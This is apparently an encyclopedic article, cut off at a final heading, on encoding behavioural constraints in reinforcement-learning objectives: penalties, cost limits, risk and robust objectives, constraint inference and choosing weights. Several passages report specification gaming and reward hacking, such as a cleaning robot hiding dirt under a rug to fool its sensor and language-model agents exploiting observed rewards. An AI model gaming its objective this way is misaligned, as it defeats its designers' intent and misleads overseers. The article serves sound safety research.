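# Building behavioural constraints into an objective function with penalties, risk terms and robust objectives

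## What an objective function is and how a constraint enters it

Building behavioural constraints into an objective function is a way to train a machine-learning system to do a task without causing certain harms. The system learns by adjusting itself to raise or lower a number, which is the value of its objective function. A designer may want a delivery robot to be quick and avoid crashes, or a chatbot to be helpful and refuse dangerous requests, and can make the number depend on both goals. Balancing the goals is hard. If the harm has too little weight, the system causes it whenever doing so improves the number, and if it has too much, the system does hardly anything.

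The policy brief *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) describes an objective function as a mathematical expression of how well a model is doing. Training makes many small changes to the model's internal numbers, each meant to lower the expression's value if it measures error or raise it if it measures success. Researchers also use "loss function", "cost function" or "reward function" for roughly the same thing. In work on safety constraints, however, "cost" usually means a measured quantity of unwanted behaviour, which the designer keeps separate from the reward for the main task.

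Much of the mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a system learns by acting and receiving feedback. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the basic loop. The system observes its situation and picks an action, the environment responds, and a reward function scores the result. The rule that maps situations to actions is the policy, and learning means finding a better one. Since the same action can turn out well or badly by chance, training aims at the expected value of the reward, which is the average over all possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. For a policy π, the expected total reward is

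R(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a discount factor, typically a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. The expected total cost C(π) has the same form, with costs in place of rewards.

### A delivery robot with four options

Suppose a robot has to deliver a parcel and can take one of three routes or stay put. Each trip is a single decision, so discounting doesn't matter and a policy is a choice from the table. The robot earns the reward for a route whether or not damage occurs on the way.

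| Option | Reward | What can go wrong | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast road | 10 | 4% chance of damage costing 100 | 4 |
| Narrow alley | 6 | Scrapes costing 2, every time | 2 |
| Slow road | 5 | 0.5% chance of damage costing 100 | 0.5 |
| Stay parked | 0 | Nothing | 0 |

The mean cost is the probability of the harm times its size: 0.04 × 100 = 4 for the fast road, 1 × 2 = 2 for the alley and 0.005 × 100 = 0.5 for the slow road. The mean doesn't show how much the cost varies between trips. Out of a hundred trips on the fast road, about ninety-six have a cost of 0 and about four have a cost of 100, while every trip through the alley has a cost of 2.

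### What designers want, what they write and what they get

If the objective contains only the reward column, the fast road scores highest. Its 4% chance of a wreck doesn't lower the score because the objective has no term for wrecks, even though the designer never chose to accept that risk. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) made this point with a robot that has to move a box across a room. If the robot gets reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock over a vase in its path. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment gives no weight to the rest, so even a tiny advantage for the task can justify a major disruption. They wrote that the designer should have formalised something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment". This is hard because a designer who thinks of the vase can penalise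 breaking it, but nobody can list every possible disruption.

Rudner and Toner separate three levels of specification that are easy to confuse. The ideal specification is what the designer wants, such as a robot that moves a mug from one place to another within a certain time, without breaking the mug or anything else. The design specification is what the designer writes down, such as an expression that encourages the robot to keep its distance from other objects and penalises it for being slow or putting the mug in the wrong place. The revealed specification is what the system does when it runs in the world. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) credits the distinction between the ideal and the design specification to Ortega and Maini (2018).

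A penalty or a limit repairs the gap between the ideal and the design. It cannot ensure that the system learns what the designer wrote, and a failure in use may come from learning or execution even when the objective is correct. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an incomplete specification is not necessarily unsafe, because the danger depends on the task, the environment and the available actions. In the robot's case, omitting the cost term matters because the route with the highest reward also has the highest mean cost. If the slow road had the highest reward, the robot would have made the same choice with or without a cost term.

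Specification gaming means meeting the letter of an objective without achieving the intended result (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind, 2020). Osei (2026) demonstrates the problem and tests a mitigation in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*. The experiment placed a simulated cleaning robot on a five-by-five grid with four patches of dirt and a bin. The robot could carry dirt to the bin or cover it with a rug. Its reward came from a sensor that counted the cells not showing dirt, so covering dirt earned as much as removing it. After training on the sensor alone, the robot scored 23 out of a possible 24 and delivered no dirt to the bin.

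Osei then defined a cost: one unit for each covered patch, plus one if the robot still held undelivered dirt when time ran out. Training subtracted twice this cost from the reward. The new robot again scored 23 on the sensor, but it covered nothing and delivered two of the four patches. In this grid the cost measures the gap exactly, since every patch that disappears from the sensor's view is either delivered or counted as a cost:

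patches gone from view = patches delivered + cost

The penalty could be this exact because Osei designed the environment and could list every way dirt might vanish without reaching the bin. Amodei and colleagues thought such a list infeasible for a real room. The penalty was also not the only difference between the two robots. The second robot trained for 800 episodes against 500 for the first, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of legitimate cleaning. In an earlier version, where new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations, performance fell back towards that of the unconstrained robot. The penalty removed the incentive to hide dirt, but the robot apparently needed examples to find the longer, legitimate route.

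The same gap appears in language models that act as agents. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave several models text versions of small grid tasks. Each task had a reward that the model could observe and a hidden score for the behaviour the designers wanted. In one task, where a shortcut runs through a hazardous area, GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 on the observed reward and 13.39 on the hidden score. The prompts left out the goal, which could explain the shortfall, so Çağatan and Zhao tested the effect of stating it in a task about completing laps of a track. Telling one model the goal raised its hidden score from −9.06 to 21.96, but a different model reached 48.42 without being told the goal. When they trained smaller models directly on the observed reward, the gap widened.

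### Hard and soft constraints

Once the designer has named a harm and found a way to measure it, they must decide how firmly to rule it out. A hard constraint excludes any solution that violates it, whatever that solution's objective value (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, *Position*, 2025). A soft constraint imposes a penalty for violations, which enough reward can outweigh.

A soft constraint is sometimes the right choice. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) contrasts a robot that could save a few steps by walking through a vase with one that has to break eggs to make an omelette. A suitably weighted penalty on disturbing the environment is larger than the gain from the shortcut but smaller than the gain from the omelette. A flat ban on breaking things would also prevent the robot from making the omelette.

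In most of the mathematics, a "hard" constraint limits only an average. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes limits on expected total cost from limits that must hold at every step, such as the greatest torque a robot arm can bear or the least distance a car must keep from others. A limit on expected cost is hard in that it rules out any policy whose average cost exceeds it, but any limit above zero on the delivery robot's mean cost can still allow a policy under which the robot is occasionally wrecked. Limits that must hold at every step are stricter and harder to learn, and engineers often enforce them with a separate filter that checks each action before the machine carries it out.

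A sufficiently clever reward function might include cost, so that it need not be separate. This idea rests on the reward hypothesis of Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, which holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) works out the conditions that goals must meet for the hypothesis to hold. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that a single reward can express only goals that are comparable and share a common measure. A designer who subtracts damage from delivery reward has therefore accepted that some number of deliveries makes up for a wreck. A single reward is enough if that describes the problem fairly, but if no number of deliveries would make up for the harm, a separate limit represents the problem more accurately.

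### The main forms

The simplest form subtracts the cost, times a fixed penalty weight w, from the reward:

maximise over π:  R(π) − w · C(π)

Kushwaha and colleagues show that, because both terms are expected sums, this is the same as ordinary training with the reward changed to r − w · c at each step. The rest of the training procedure can stay the same, which explains much of the method's appeal. The weight w sets how much reward one unit of cost is worth, and the designer has to determine it from domain knowledge or data.

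The designer can instead state how much cost is acceptable:

maximise over π:  R(π)  subject to  C(π) ≤ d

Here d is the limit, in the same units as the cost. This step-by-step decision problem is a constrained Markov decision process, the standard setting for research on safe reinforcement learning. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the reward as measuring task performance and the cost as measuring safety. A problem can have several costs, each with its own limit, provided that at least one policy meets them all. The delivery robot always has such a policy, since it can stay parked. The usual way to solve the problem reintroduces the penalty as a multiplier, which training raises while the cost is above the limit and lowers while it is below.

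Both of these forms treat cost as an average, and so neither can tell a certain scrape from a rare wreck with the same mean. A risk-sensitive objective looks at the bad tail of outcomes:

maximise over π:  R(π) − w · CVaR(α)

*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines conditional value at risk (CVaR) as the average cost in the worst fraction α of cases. If α is 5%, CVaR is the average cost of the worst one in twenty trips. If α is 100%, CVaR covers all the trips, so it equals the mean cost and the formula reduces to the simple penalty. As α shrinks towards zero, CVaR approaches the cost of the worst possible outcome. Other risk measures can replace CVaR, and *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) lists several, including one based on the variance of outcomes. A designer can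 also put a limit on CVaR instead of subtracting it.

All three formulas take the probabilities as known. A robust objective drops that assumption and scores each policy by its worst result over an uncertainty set U, the collection of models m that the designer thinks might be true:

maximise over π:  the minimum over m in U of  [ R(π, m) − w · C(π, m) ]

Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, writes this with a single return, which the bracket above replaces with the penalised reward. He describes the usual reading as a game between the designer and an adversary, sometimes called Nature. The designer picks a policy, and the adversary picks the model from the set that is worst for that policy. The designer wants the policy with the best worst-case result. The adversary is only a way of picturing the minimum and doesn't imply that the world is hostile.

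Tail-risk and robust objectives can look alike because both focus on bad results, but they address different kinds of uncertainty. *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) associates risk-averse objectives with randomness within a model and robust objectives with uncertainty about the model's parameters. For the delivery robot, the 4% chance of damage on the fast road is randomness of the kind that CVaR measures. If the true chance might be 8% instead, the model's parameters are uncertain, and guarding against that error requires an uncertainty set that contains both values.

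## Deciding whether a behaviour is a requirement or a preference, and how to measure it

Ramirez and colleagues argue that designers should choose between a penalty and a limit based on what the problem demands, before they choose an algorithm. If a quantity must stay above or below a meaningful threshold, or within a meaningful range, it is a requirement, and the designer should state it as a limit. If the designer only wants less of it, or regards it as one aim among several, a penalty fits better. A model that has to run on a phone is useless if it exceeds the phone's memory, so memory use is a requirement. Jerky movement in a robot arm may be undesirable even if no particular amount makes the arm unacceptable, so it suits a penalty.

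Some rules look like requirements until an exception comes up. In *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues ask whether a driver should break the speed limit in an emergency. A designer who thinks so is treating the limit as a strong preference and should use a penalty, as with the robot that has to break eggs to make an omelette.

### Accountability for weights and limits

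Ramirez and colleagues also argue that limits make it easier to hold designers to account. A limit is a claim about the finished system that is either true or false, so other people can check it and object to it. Anyone who relaxes the requirement has to change the stated limit. With a penalty, the designer can relax the requirement by lowering the weight, which looks like routine tuning. Their example is a classifier that should treat two groups equally. A team lowers the weight on the gap between the groups, gains some accuracy and reports only the accuracy. Other people could still measure the gap, but the team never stated an acceptable level to compare it with.

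In the delivery robot example, lowering the penalty weight from 1.5 to 1.4 switches the robot from the slow road to the fast one and raises its chance of a wreck from 0.5% to 4%. At a weight of 1.5, the slow road scores 5 − 1.5 × 0.5 = 4.25 and the fast road scores 10 − 1.5 × 4 = 4. At 1.4, the scores are 4.3 and 4.4. To allow the same switch under a limit, the designer would have to raise the permitted mean cost from 0.5 to 4, and a reviewer would probably question such a large change.

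Ramirez and colleagues support this argument with examples rather than a study of how engineering teams behave. A limit also protects only against changes to the limit itself, so a team could keep the number and narrow the definition of the cost, for instance by no longer counting minor damage.

A limit can impose a sharper cutoff than the problem warrants. Under a limit of 0.5, a policy with a mean cost of 0.51 is unacceptable, and the constraint does nothing to lower the cost further once it reaches 0.5. A strict limit makes sense for a phone's memory, but less sense for a soft preference or a rough proxy with no obvious threshold, where the designer would have to invent the number.

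### Turning a behaviour into a cost

Both penalties and limits need a cost, which the designer can define in several ways. One is to count events, as Osei did with covered patches of dirt. The right limit on a count depends on how long the system runs, since three bumps may be too many for a short trip but very few for a week's work. Another is to use a severity score, which gives worse events a higher cost. The delivery robot's designer did this, and so treated a wreck costing 100 as being as bad as fifty scrapes costing 2 each. A simpler option is an indicator, which equals 1 when the behaviour occurs and 0 when it doesn't.

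The choice of measure can change which option looks safest. The table gives three possible costs for the delivery robot's routes.

| Route | Mean severity | Chance of any damage | Chance of a wreck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast road | 4 | 4% | 4% |
| Narrow alley | 2 | 100% | 0% |
| Slow road | 0.5 | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The fast road is the worst route by mean severity. The alley is by far the worst when measured by an indicator for any damage, but it scores perfectly when the indicator counts only wrecks. If scrapes and wrecks both matter, the designer can give each its own indicator and limit, which avoids having to say how many scrapes equal a wreck.

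The main attraction of indicators is that people can understand the limits. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, observe that limits on arbitrary costs are hard to choose by intuition. They cite earlier researchers who had to train an unconstrained system first, just to find out what range of costs was typical. With an indicator I, the expected total cost has a direct meaning:

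E[ I₀ + γI₁ + γ²I₂ + … ] = Z × (share of time the behaviour occurs)

Here Z is the sum 1 + γ + γ² + … over the length of the task, and the discount factor γ gives later steps less weight in the share. Over 100 steps with γ = 0.99, Z is about 63.4, so a designer who wanted to allow a behaviour 10% of the time would have to set a limit of 6.34 on the discounted total. Dividing the total by Z lets the designer set the limit as 10% instead. In practice, Roy and colleagues skip the discounting here and take a plain average over all the recorded steps.

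Ubisoft, the video game company where Roy did this research, gives the example of a computer-controlled character that finds its way around a map but keeps jumping for no reason. It is hard to decide how many points the character should lose for each jump, but much easier to say that it may jump up to 10% of the time, which still lets it jump where the terrain requires it. In another task, Roy and colleagues wanted the character to look at a marker 90% of the time and stay out of lava 99% of the time.

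The designer can also use an indicator to require a behaviour, by replacing I with 1 − I and limiting how often the behaviour is absent. Ordinary bonuses and penalties are less convenient for this, because a bonus at every step may lead a character to put off finishing the task, and a penalty at every step may lead it to try to end the task early.

All of this assumes that software can detect the behaviour. For physical systems, the designer can often define it with sensor readings. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot to walk and defined safe walking as keeping its base at least 0.67 metres off the ground, its tilt within set angles and its centre of pressure between its feet. A harmful sentence can't be defined this way, so designers of language models usually need a learned detector, which makes its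 own errors.

### Averages, episodes and single steps

A limit on the share of time spent in a state doesn't control how that time is spread across episodes. Suppose each episode (one complete run of the task) has 500 steps. A character that may spend 1% of its time in lava can spend five steps there in every episode. That may be acceptable in a game, but if a single touch would destroy a real robot, the designer needs to limit the chance of any contact during an episode.

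*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) reviews seven common formulations, which fall into five groups. E stands for an average and P for a probability.

| What the limit covers | Condition |
|---|---|
| Average over episodes | E[total cost] ≤ d |
| Average at each step | E[cost at step t] ≤ dₜ for every t |
| Chance of failure in an episode | P(any unsafe step) ≤ δ |
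| Every episode | P(total cost ≤ d) = 1 |
| Every step | P(cost at step t ≤ dₜ) = 1 for every t |

Changing the level can reverse whether a policy is allowed. If the delivery robot's mean cost must not exceed 1, it can take the slow road on every trip, but it can't take the alley on every trip. If the cost must not exceed 2 on any trip, the alley is allowed because it never costs more than 2, but the slow road is not allowed because it has a 0.5% chance of a wreck.

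*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) shows that a policy can meet a limit on average while far exceeding it in some episodes. In its example, each move to the left brings one unit of reward and one unit of damage, and a move to the right ends both. If damage must never exceed 5, the best policy goes left five times and then right, so every episode has exactly 5 units of damage. If damage must only average 5, a policy that goes left with probability 5/6 at each step earns the same average reward. About one episode in six then has no damage, and about one in six has 10 units or more. The stricter limit does not reduce average reward in this example, but Wachi and colleagues note that limits which must always hold usually do.

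Limits on the chance of failure in an episode are hard to train on directly. Mestres and colleagues found that a single pass-or-fail cost for the whole episode tended to stall learning, possibly because the signal was so sparse. They used a cost at each step instead, which works because the probability of at least one unsafe step can't exceed the expected number of unsafe steps. If an episode has N steps and the acceptable chance of failure is δ, it is enough to keep the average share of unsafe steps below δ/N. Their humanoid made 500 decisions per episode, so keeping that share below 0.002% would keep the chance of failure below 1%.

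The converted limit can be much stricter than the original. A robot that falls in one episode out of a hundred and then lies on the floor for 50 steps has a 1% chance of failure, but it averages 0.5 unsafe steps per episode, fifty times what the converted limit allows. Discounting, by contrast, weakens the guarantee because later failures count for less. Mestres and colleagues got better results with a discount factor below 1, but by their formula, a factor of 0.99 over 500 steps would raise the guaranteed limit on the chance of failure from 1% to about 30%.

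Averages can also hide failures in situations that rarely arise. A self-driving car might meet a certain kind of junction on one trip in 1,000 and crash there half the time. Its average of one crash in 2,000 trips would satisfy a limit of one in 1,000, even though the car is plainly unsafe at that junction. *Uniformly Safe RL with Objective Suppression for Multi-Constraint Safety-Critical Applications* (Zhou, Booher and colleagues, 2024) proposes a uniformly constrained decision process, which applies the limit to the expected future cost (here, crashes) from every situation the policy can reach, however rarely. The car would fail because it has a 50% chance of crashing once it reaches the junction.

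Zhou and colleagues prefer a uniform limit on expected future cost to a ban on risky states. When two cars meet at a narrow corridor, entering is riskier than giving way, so a ban would keep the car out. The limit lets the car enter if it has learned to negotiate the corridor safely. Their training method only approximates this limit, by reducing the influence of reward where predicted risk is high. It cut collisions by 33% in a simulated walking task and at least halved violations in a driving benchmark. Those results show fewer failures overall, but not that the limit holds in every situation.

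### Inferring constraints from demonstrations

Sometimes nobody can write a constraint down, but people can demonstrate behaviour that respects it. If skilled drivers could save time by cutting through a courtyard and none of them ever does, there is probably some reason to stay out of it. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this reasoning into an algorithm. It needs a model of the environment, a known reward, such as a preference for short routes, and a set of demonstrations. It assumes that people choose well but imperfectly, so that routes with more reward are exponentially more likely:

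P(route) = e^R(route) / S

S is the sum of e^R over all the routes that are allowed. Banning routes makes S smaller, which makes each remaining route more likely. The algorithm looks for bans that make the demonstrated routes as likely as possible:

1. Predict how often people would enter each location, take each action or encounter each feature of the environment if there were no hidden constraint.
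2. Discard every candidate that appears in any demonstration, since a ban on it would make that demonstration impossible.
3. Ban the remaining candidate that the model expected to see most often.
4. Update the predictions and repeat, stopping when another ban would barely improve the match with the demonstrations.

Suppose the model predicts that 60% of drivers will cross the courtyard, and none do. Banning the courtyard makes every other route 1/0.4 = 2.5 times as likely, which is strong evidence for the ban. The stopping rule is needed because banning everything the demonstrators happened not to do would match their behaviour best.

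Scobee and Sastry tested the algorithm on a simulated grid and on recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle. They got the reward for the second test by first recording people crossing the same floor with nothing in the way. The algorithm correctly placed an obstacle in the middle of the floor, but it missed some of the blocked squares and marked three that were free. On the grid, it failed to find a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, a move that would have been rare even without the ban because the goal was to the right.

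That failure reflects a general limit of the approach, because demonstrations provide evidence only of constraints that people had a reason to break. They provide no evidence of a rule against something rare and pointless, even if breaking it would be catastrophic. Carelessness is also a problem, because step 2 removes any rule that even one demonstrator breaks once. Choosing demonstrations more carefully may help fill gaps in the evidence, and *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) presents a method for selecting which ones to request.

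The reward has to be known because, as *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out, different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same behaviour. Drivers might avoid the courtyard because it is forbidden or because they dislike the cobbles. Methods of this kind usually take the reward as given and look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the behaviour the reward doesn't. Even then, the result doesn't show why people avoid something. In Scobee and Sastry's example, a car never exceeds 100 km/h because of the law and never accelerates beyond 4 m/s² because of its engine. Their algorithm would treat both limits as constraints, but a designer applying the data to a more powerful car would want to keep only the speed limit.

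The demonstrations also don't settle whether a rule is a requirement or a preference. Scobee and Sastry assume that every constraint is hard. Glazier and colleagues instead infer a penalty for each behaviour, in the same units as the reward, by comparing the reward that would explain the demonstrations with the reward for the task alone. A large penalty suggests strong aversion, but someone still has to decide whether a large enough reward may outweigh it.

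In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) learn constraints without a ready-made model of the environment or a list of candidate constraints. They learn how the environment responds from the demonstrations, then simulate small changes to the expert's actions. If a changed path would have scored higher, and the expert was choosing the best permitted path, then the changed path must break a constraint. A neural network learns the forbidden region from these simulated violations, so no real system has to commit any.

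In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the inferred and true forbidden regions averaged 0.707, where 1 is a perfect match. The best earlier method in the comparison scored 0.425, even though it also had data that could include violations. A planner using the inferred regions spent 4% to 9% of its time in forbidden regions, but a planner with the true map also spent up to 6% of its time in them because it clipped corners. The main method assumes the reward is known, and its simulations become less reliable the further they move from what the expert did.

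*Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (Chua, Wang and Yao, 2025) applies the idea to language. It proposes learning both the reward and the constraints from good and bad examples, such as a polite answer and an insulting one. Bad examples can reveal rules that good examples alone would not, provided that someone has collected an example of each harm. The proof-of-concept experiment used a text-based navigation game, where danger zones are much easier to identify than harmful advice.

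## Setting weights and limits from domain knowledge and data

Once the designer can measure a cost, they still need to choose a weight for a penalty or a level for a limit. Weights are harder to choose, because each one sets how much the cost matters relative to everything else in the objective. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists what a designer would have to weigh for a self-driving car, including progress, travel time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear, the passengers' experience and effects on people outside the car. These come in different units, and even the consequences of breaking the law, such as fines, hours in court or time in prison, have no obvious rate of exchange. Passengers, pedestrians, residents, manufacturers and regulators also have different interests and would probably choose different weights, and the right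 balance may vary by region.

Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning in the Context of Autonomous Driving*, point out that a hand-set collision penalty is hard to interpret because its effect depends on the size of the other reward terms. Two of the reward functions that Knox and colleagues examined subtract 10 points for a collision. In one, the car earns 1 point for crossing an intersection, so a collision cancels the reward from ten crossings. In the other, a car moving at 5 metres per second earns about 5 points every tenth of a second, so a collision cancels the reward from a fifth of a second of driving.

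Overlapping terms can penalise the same harm twice. If one term penalises collisions and another penalises repair costs, both count damage to the car, however sensibly the designer sets each weight. The designer can't drop either term, because collisions also hurt people and repair costs also cover ordinary wear. Knox and colleagues suggest splitting the collision term into harm to people and animals, damage to other objects, and repairs, and then counting the repairs only once. Missing terms leave harm unpenalised, as with the vase in the path of the box-moving robot.

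Adjusting the weights cannot fix a term that measures the wrong thing. Suppose the progress term measures the share of the route that the car covers. A car that always stops halfway then scores the same on average as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, although most passengers would prefer a cancelled trip to being left halfway. The best weights can also depend on the driving context or the manoeuvre, as Abouelazm and colleagues note, but none of the papers they reviewed adapted the reward function to context.

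### Deriving a penalty from a tolerable accident rate

A designer who can't say how many points an accident should cost may still be able to say how often one would be acceptable. Knox and colleagues connect the two through an indifference point, which is the accident rate at which acting and doing nothing have the same expected score:

N = (1 − q) · S + q · A

Here S is the score for success, N is the score for doing nothing, A is the score for an accident and q is the chance of an accident. Rearranging the equation gives the gap that the objective needs between a success and an accident:

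S − A = (S − N) / q

The designer divides what a successful trip gains over staying put by the tolerable chance of a crash. The result is how far below a successful trip a crash must score. In an example from Knox and colleagues, a successful drive scores 10, staying parked scores −5 and a crash scores −10. Driving and parking are equally good when the chance of a crash is 75%, so driving beats parking as long as the car succeeds more than once for every three crashes. To lower this indifference point to one crash in 10,000 drives without changing the other scores, the designer would have to score a crash at −149,990.

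The same calculation works for the delivery robot, which earns 10 on the fast road and 0 when parked. If the designer would tolerate one accident in 10,000 runs, the penalty per accident has to be 10 / 0.0001 = 100,000. The penalty in the original table was 100, which implies a tolerance of one accident in ten runs. The fast road's 4% risk was well below that, so driving scored higher than parking.

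A penalty of 100,000 for damage with a cost of 100 corresponds to a weight of 1,000 per unit of cost. Applying that weight to every route gives these scores:

| Option | Score at weight 1 | Score at weight 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast road | 10 − 4 = 6 | 10 − 4,000 = −3,990 |
| Narrow alley | 6 − 2 = 4 | 6 − 2,000 = −1,994 |
| Slow road | 5 − 0.5 = 4.5 | 5 − 500 = −495 |
| Stay parked | 0 | 0 |

All three routes now score below staying parked, so the robot does not move. This is the correct result for the tolerance the designer stated, though it may look like a training failure. The fast road has 400 times the tolerable accident rate, and the slow road has 50 times. To get deliveries, the designer has to build a safer robot or accept a higher accident rate.

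The alley loses only because the severity scale treats a scrape as a fiftieth of a wreck, so each trip's scrapes now subtract 2,000 points. If the designer raised only the penalty for wrecks and left the scrapes at 2, the alley would score 4 and win. A tolerance for wrecks therefore determines the penalty for wrecks but not for scrapes.

The designer could also use the tolerable rate directly as a limit, requiring the chance of a wreck to stay at or below 0.01%. The limit needs no conversion into points and doesn't depend on the size of the reward. The penalty of 100,000 is right only for a delivery worth 10. If an urgent parcel were worth 1,000, the slow road would score 1,000 − 500 = 500, and the robot would set off despite a 0.5% chance of a wreck, whereas the limit would keep it parked.

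Both methods require a tolerable rate. For driving, Knox and colleagues take rough bounds from how society treats human drivers. The United States lets 16-year-olds drive and forbids drunk driving, so the crash rate it tolerates presumably lies between those of sober and drunk teenagers. For the lower bound, they use police-reported collisions per kilometre for drivers aged 16 to 17. They multiply this by 37 to estimate the rate for drunk drivers of that age.

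Official statistics on self-driving cars are a less direct guide. California requires companies to report each collision, as well as disengagements, in which a safety driver takes over or the system switches off. Distance per disengagement doesn't account for how hard the route was or how bad the outcome would have been, and it depends on the safety drivers' habits. Drivers who take over at the first sign of trouble prevent collisions but add disengagements, so the car looks better on collisions and worse on distance per disengagement.

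### What published driving rewards implied

Knox and colleagues used these calculations to check reward functions from research on autonomous driving. They reviewed 19 publications and studied ten in detail, mostly through correspondence with the researchers. Nine of the ten gave enough information to compare a car that stays parked with a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine reward functions scored the crashing car higher than the parked one. One of the seven came from a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

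The other two reward functions put the outcomes in the right order, but they still implied very high tolerance for crashes. One of them is the intersection reward described above, which Isele and colleagues published in 2018. The car gains 1 point for crossing, loses 10 for a collision and loses 0.01 for every fifth of a second that passes. Waiting out a 20-second limit therefore costs 1 point. Leaving aside the small time cost of the crossing itself, the indifference point is two crashes in every eleven attempts:

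(9/11) × 1 + (2/11) × (−10) = −1

Knox and colleagues converted such indifference points into kilometres per collision and compared them with estimates for human drivers. Even the strictest of the nine reward functions would score driving above parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as they estimated a drunk 16- or 17-year-old would.

These figures depend on assumptions about speeds, route lengths and what counts as a good drive, but the gap between the rewards and human driving is so large that reasonable changes to those assumptions would hardly matter. The ten papers date from 2017 to 2020 and mostly concern simulators, so the results reflect researchers' habits more than the cars now on the road.

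The review also found that designers often rewarded a way of driving instead of its results. Thirteen of the 19 publications clearly did this, for instance by penalising lane changes or rewarding distance from other cars. Such terms, called reward shaping, can speed up learning, but they add weights that aren't based on what anyone wants from a trip. A penalty for changing lanes also discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Knox and colleagues studied eight papers with clear shaping in detail, and none explicitly separated the shaping terms from the true reward.

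### When the right penalty stops a beginner from learning

Knox and colleagues accept that strict penalties can prevent learning, but they don't think this justifies a lenient reward, because the reward describes the task and the task doesn't depend on the learner's skill. The problem arises because a robot that has just started training crashes often, so under a realistic penalty its best option is to stay still. It then gets no practice and never becomes good enough for driving to score higher than staying still.

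The delivery robot shows how the same penalty can suit a skilled policy and stop an unskilled one. Suppose that with practice the robot could cut its accident rate on the fast road from 4% to one in 20,000. At a penalty of 100,000, the skilled robot would score 10 − 5 = 5 and should drive. The beginner scores −3,990 and should park. The accident rate at which driving stops being worthwhile is 10 divided by the penalty:

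| Penalty per accident | Driving beats parking below |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.01% |

Knox and colleagues propose starting with a small collision weight and raising it gradually to its true value as the policy improves. The delivery robot could begin with a penalty of 100, at which driving is still worthwhile despite its 4% accident rate. The designer would raise the penalty to 1,000 only once the rate had fallen below 1%, and would work through the rest of the table in the same way. If the penalty rises faster than the robot improves, the robot parks and learning stops. The temporary weights are only for training, and the final policy must be judged against the full penalty.

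They also suggest starting from a policy that is already fairly good, which would let training begin further down the table. They tested neither remedy, and they list learning from a properly strict reward as a topic for further research. Raising the penalty gradually also has a drawback outside a simulator, because the robot has most of its accidents while the penalty for them is lowest.

### Putting every term in money

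If every term has the same unit, the designer can add the terms without weights. For driving, Knox and colleagues suggest using money as the unit, so that the objective is the expected change in net profit for everyone the trip affects. Fuel and repairs already have prices. For outcomes that don't, such as a frightening ride, the designer could estimate what people would pay to avoid them. Knox and colleagues knew of no earlier driving system trained on such an objective, but they were surprised at how many outcomes already had usable prices.

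Even the risk of death can be given a monetary value, called the value of a statistical life. It is the amount people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying, summed until the reductions equal one expected death. If a million people would each pay $11.60 to lower their own risk by one in a million, they would pay $11.6 million in total to prevent one death on average. The US Department of Transportation used a value of $11.6 million in 2020.

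At this price, a trip worth $10 more to its passenger than staying at home breaks even at a death rate of 10 / 11,600,000, or about one death in 1.16 million trips. A designer can compare that rate with the one people say they would accept. If the two are far apart, at least one of them needs to be rechecked.

The $11.6 million value is a price for small changes in risk, so it doesn't mean that anyone would accept certain death for that amount. It covers only deaths, so the designer still has to price injuries and fear. What people will pay also depends on what they can afford, so using separate values for rich and poor districts would make a car drive more carefully in the rich ones. The passenger receives the $10 benefit, but a pedestrian who gets nothing may bear much of the risk.

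Like any single reward, a money objective also lets a large enough benefit outweigh any harm. The benefit of a billion trips worth $10 each would outweigh up to about 860 deaths.

Another way to avoid weights is to rank the goals. Abouelazm and colleagues describe lexicographic ordering, in which the system deals with the goals strictly in order of importance. A car might first keep its risk of collision below a threshold, then obey traffic rules among the options that remain, and consider comfort last. No gain in comfort can then justify extra risk. But the designer still has to choose a threshold for each goal, and the method cannot treat two goals as equally important. Abouelazm and colleagues recommend looking at rulebooks, which rank rules and are used to compare manoeuvres by the rules they break, without thresholds. Planning software for autonomous cars has used rulebooks successfully,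 though sometimes with only a few critical rules.

### Trial and error

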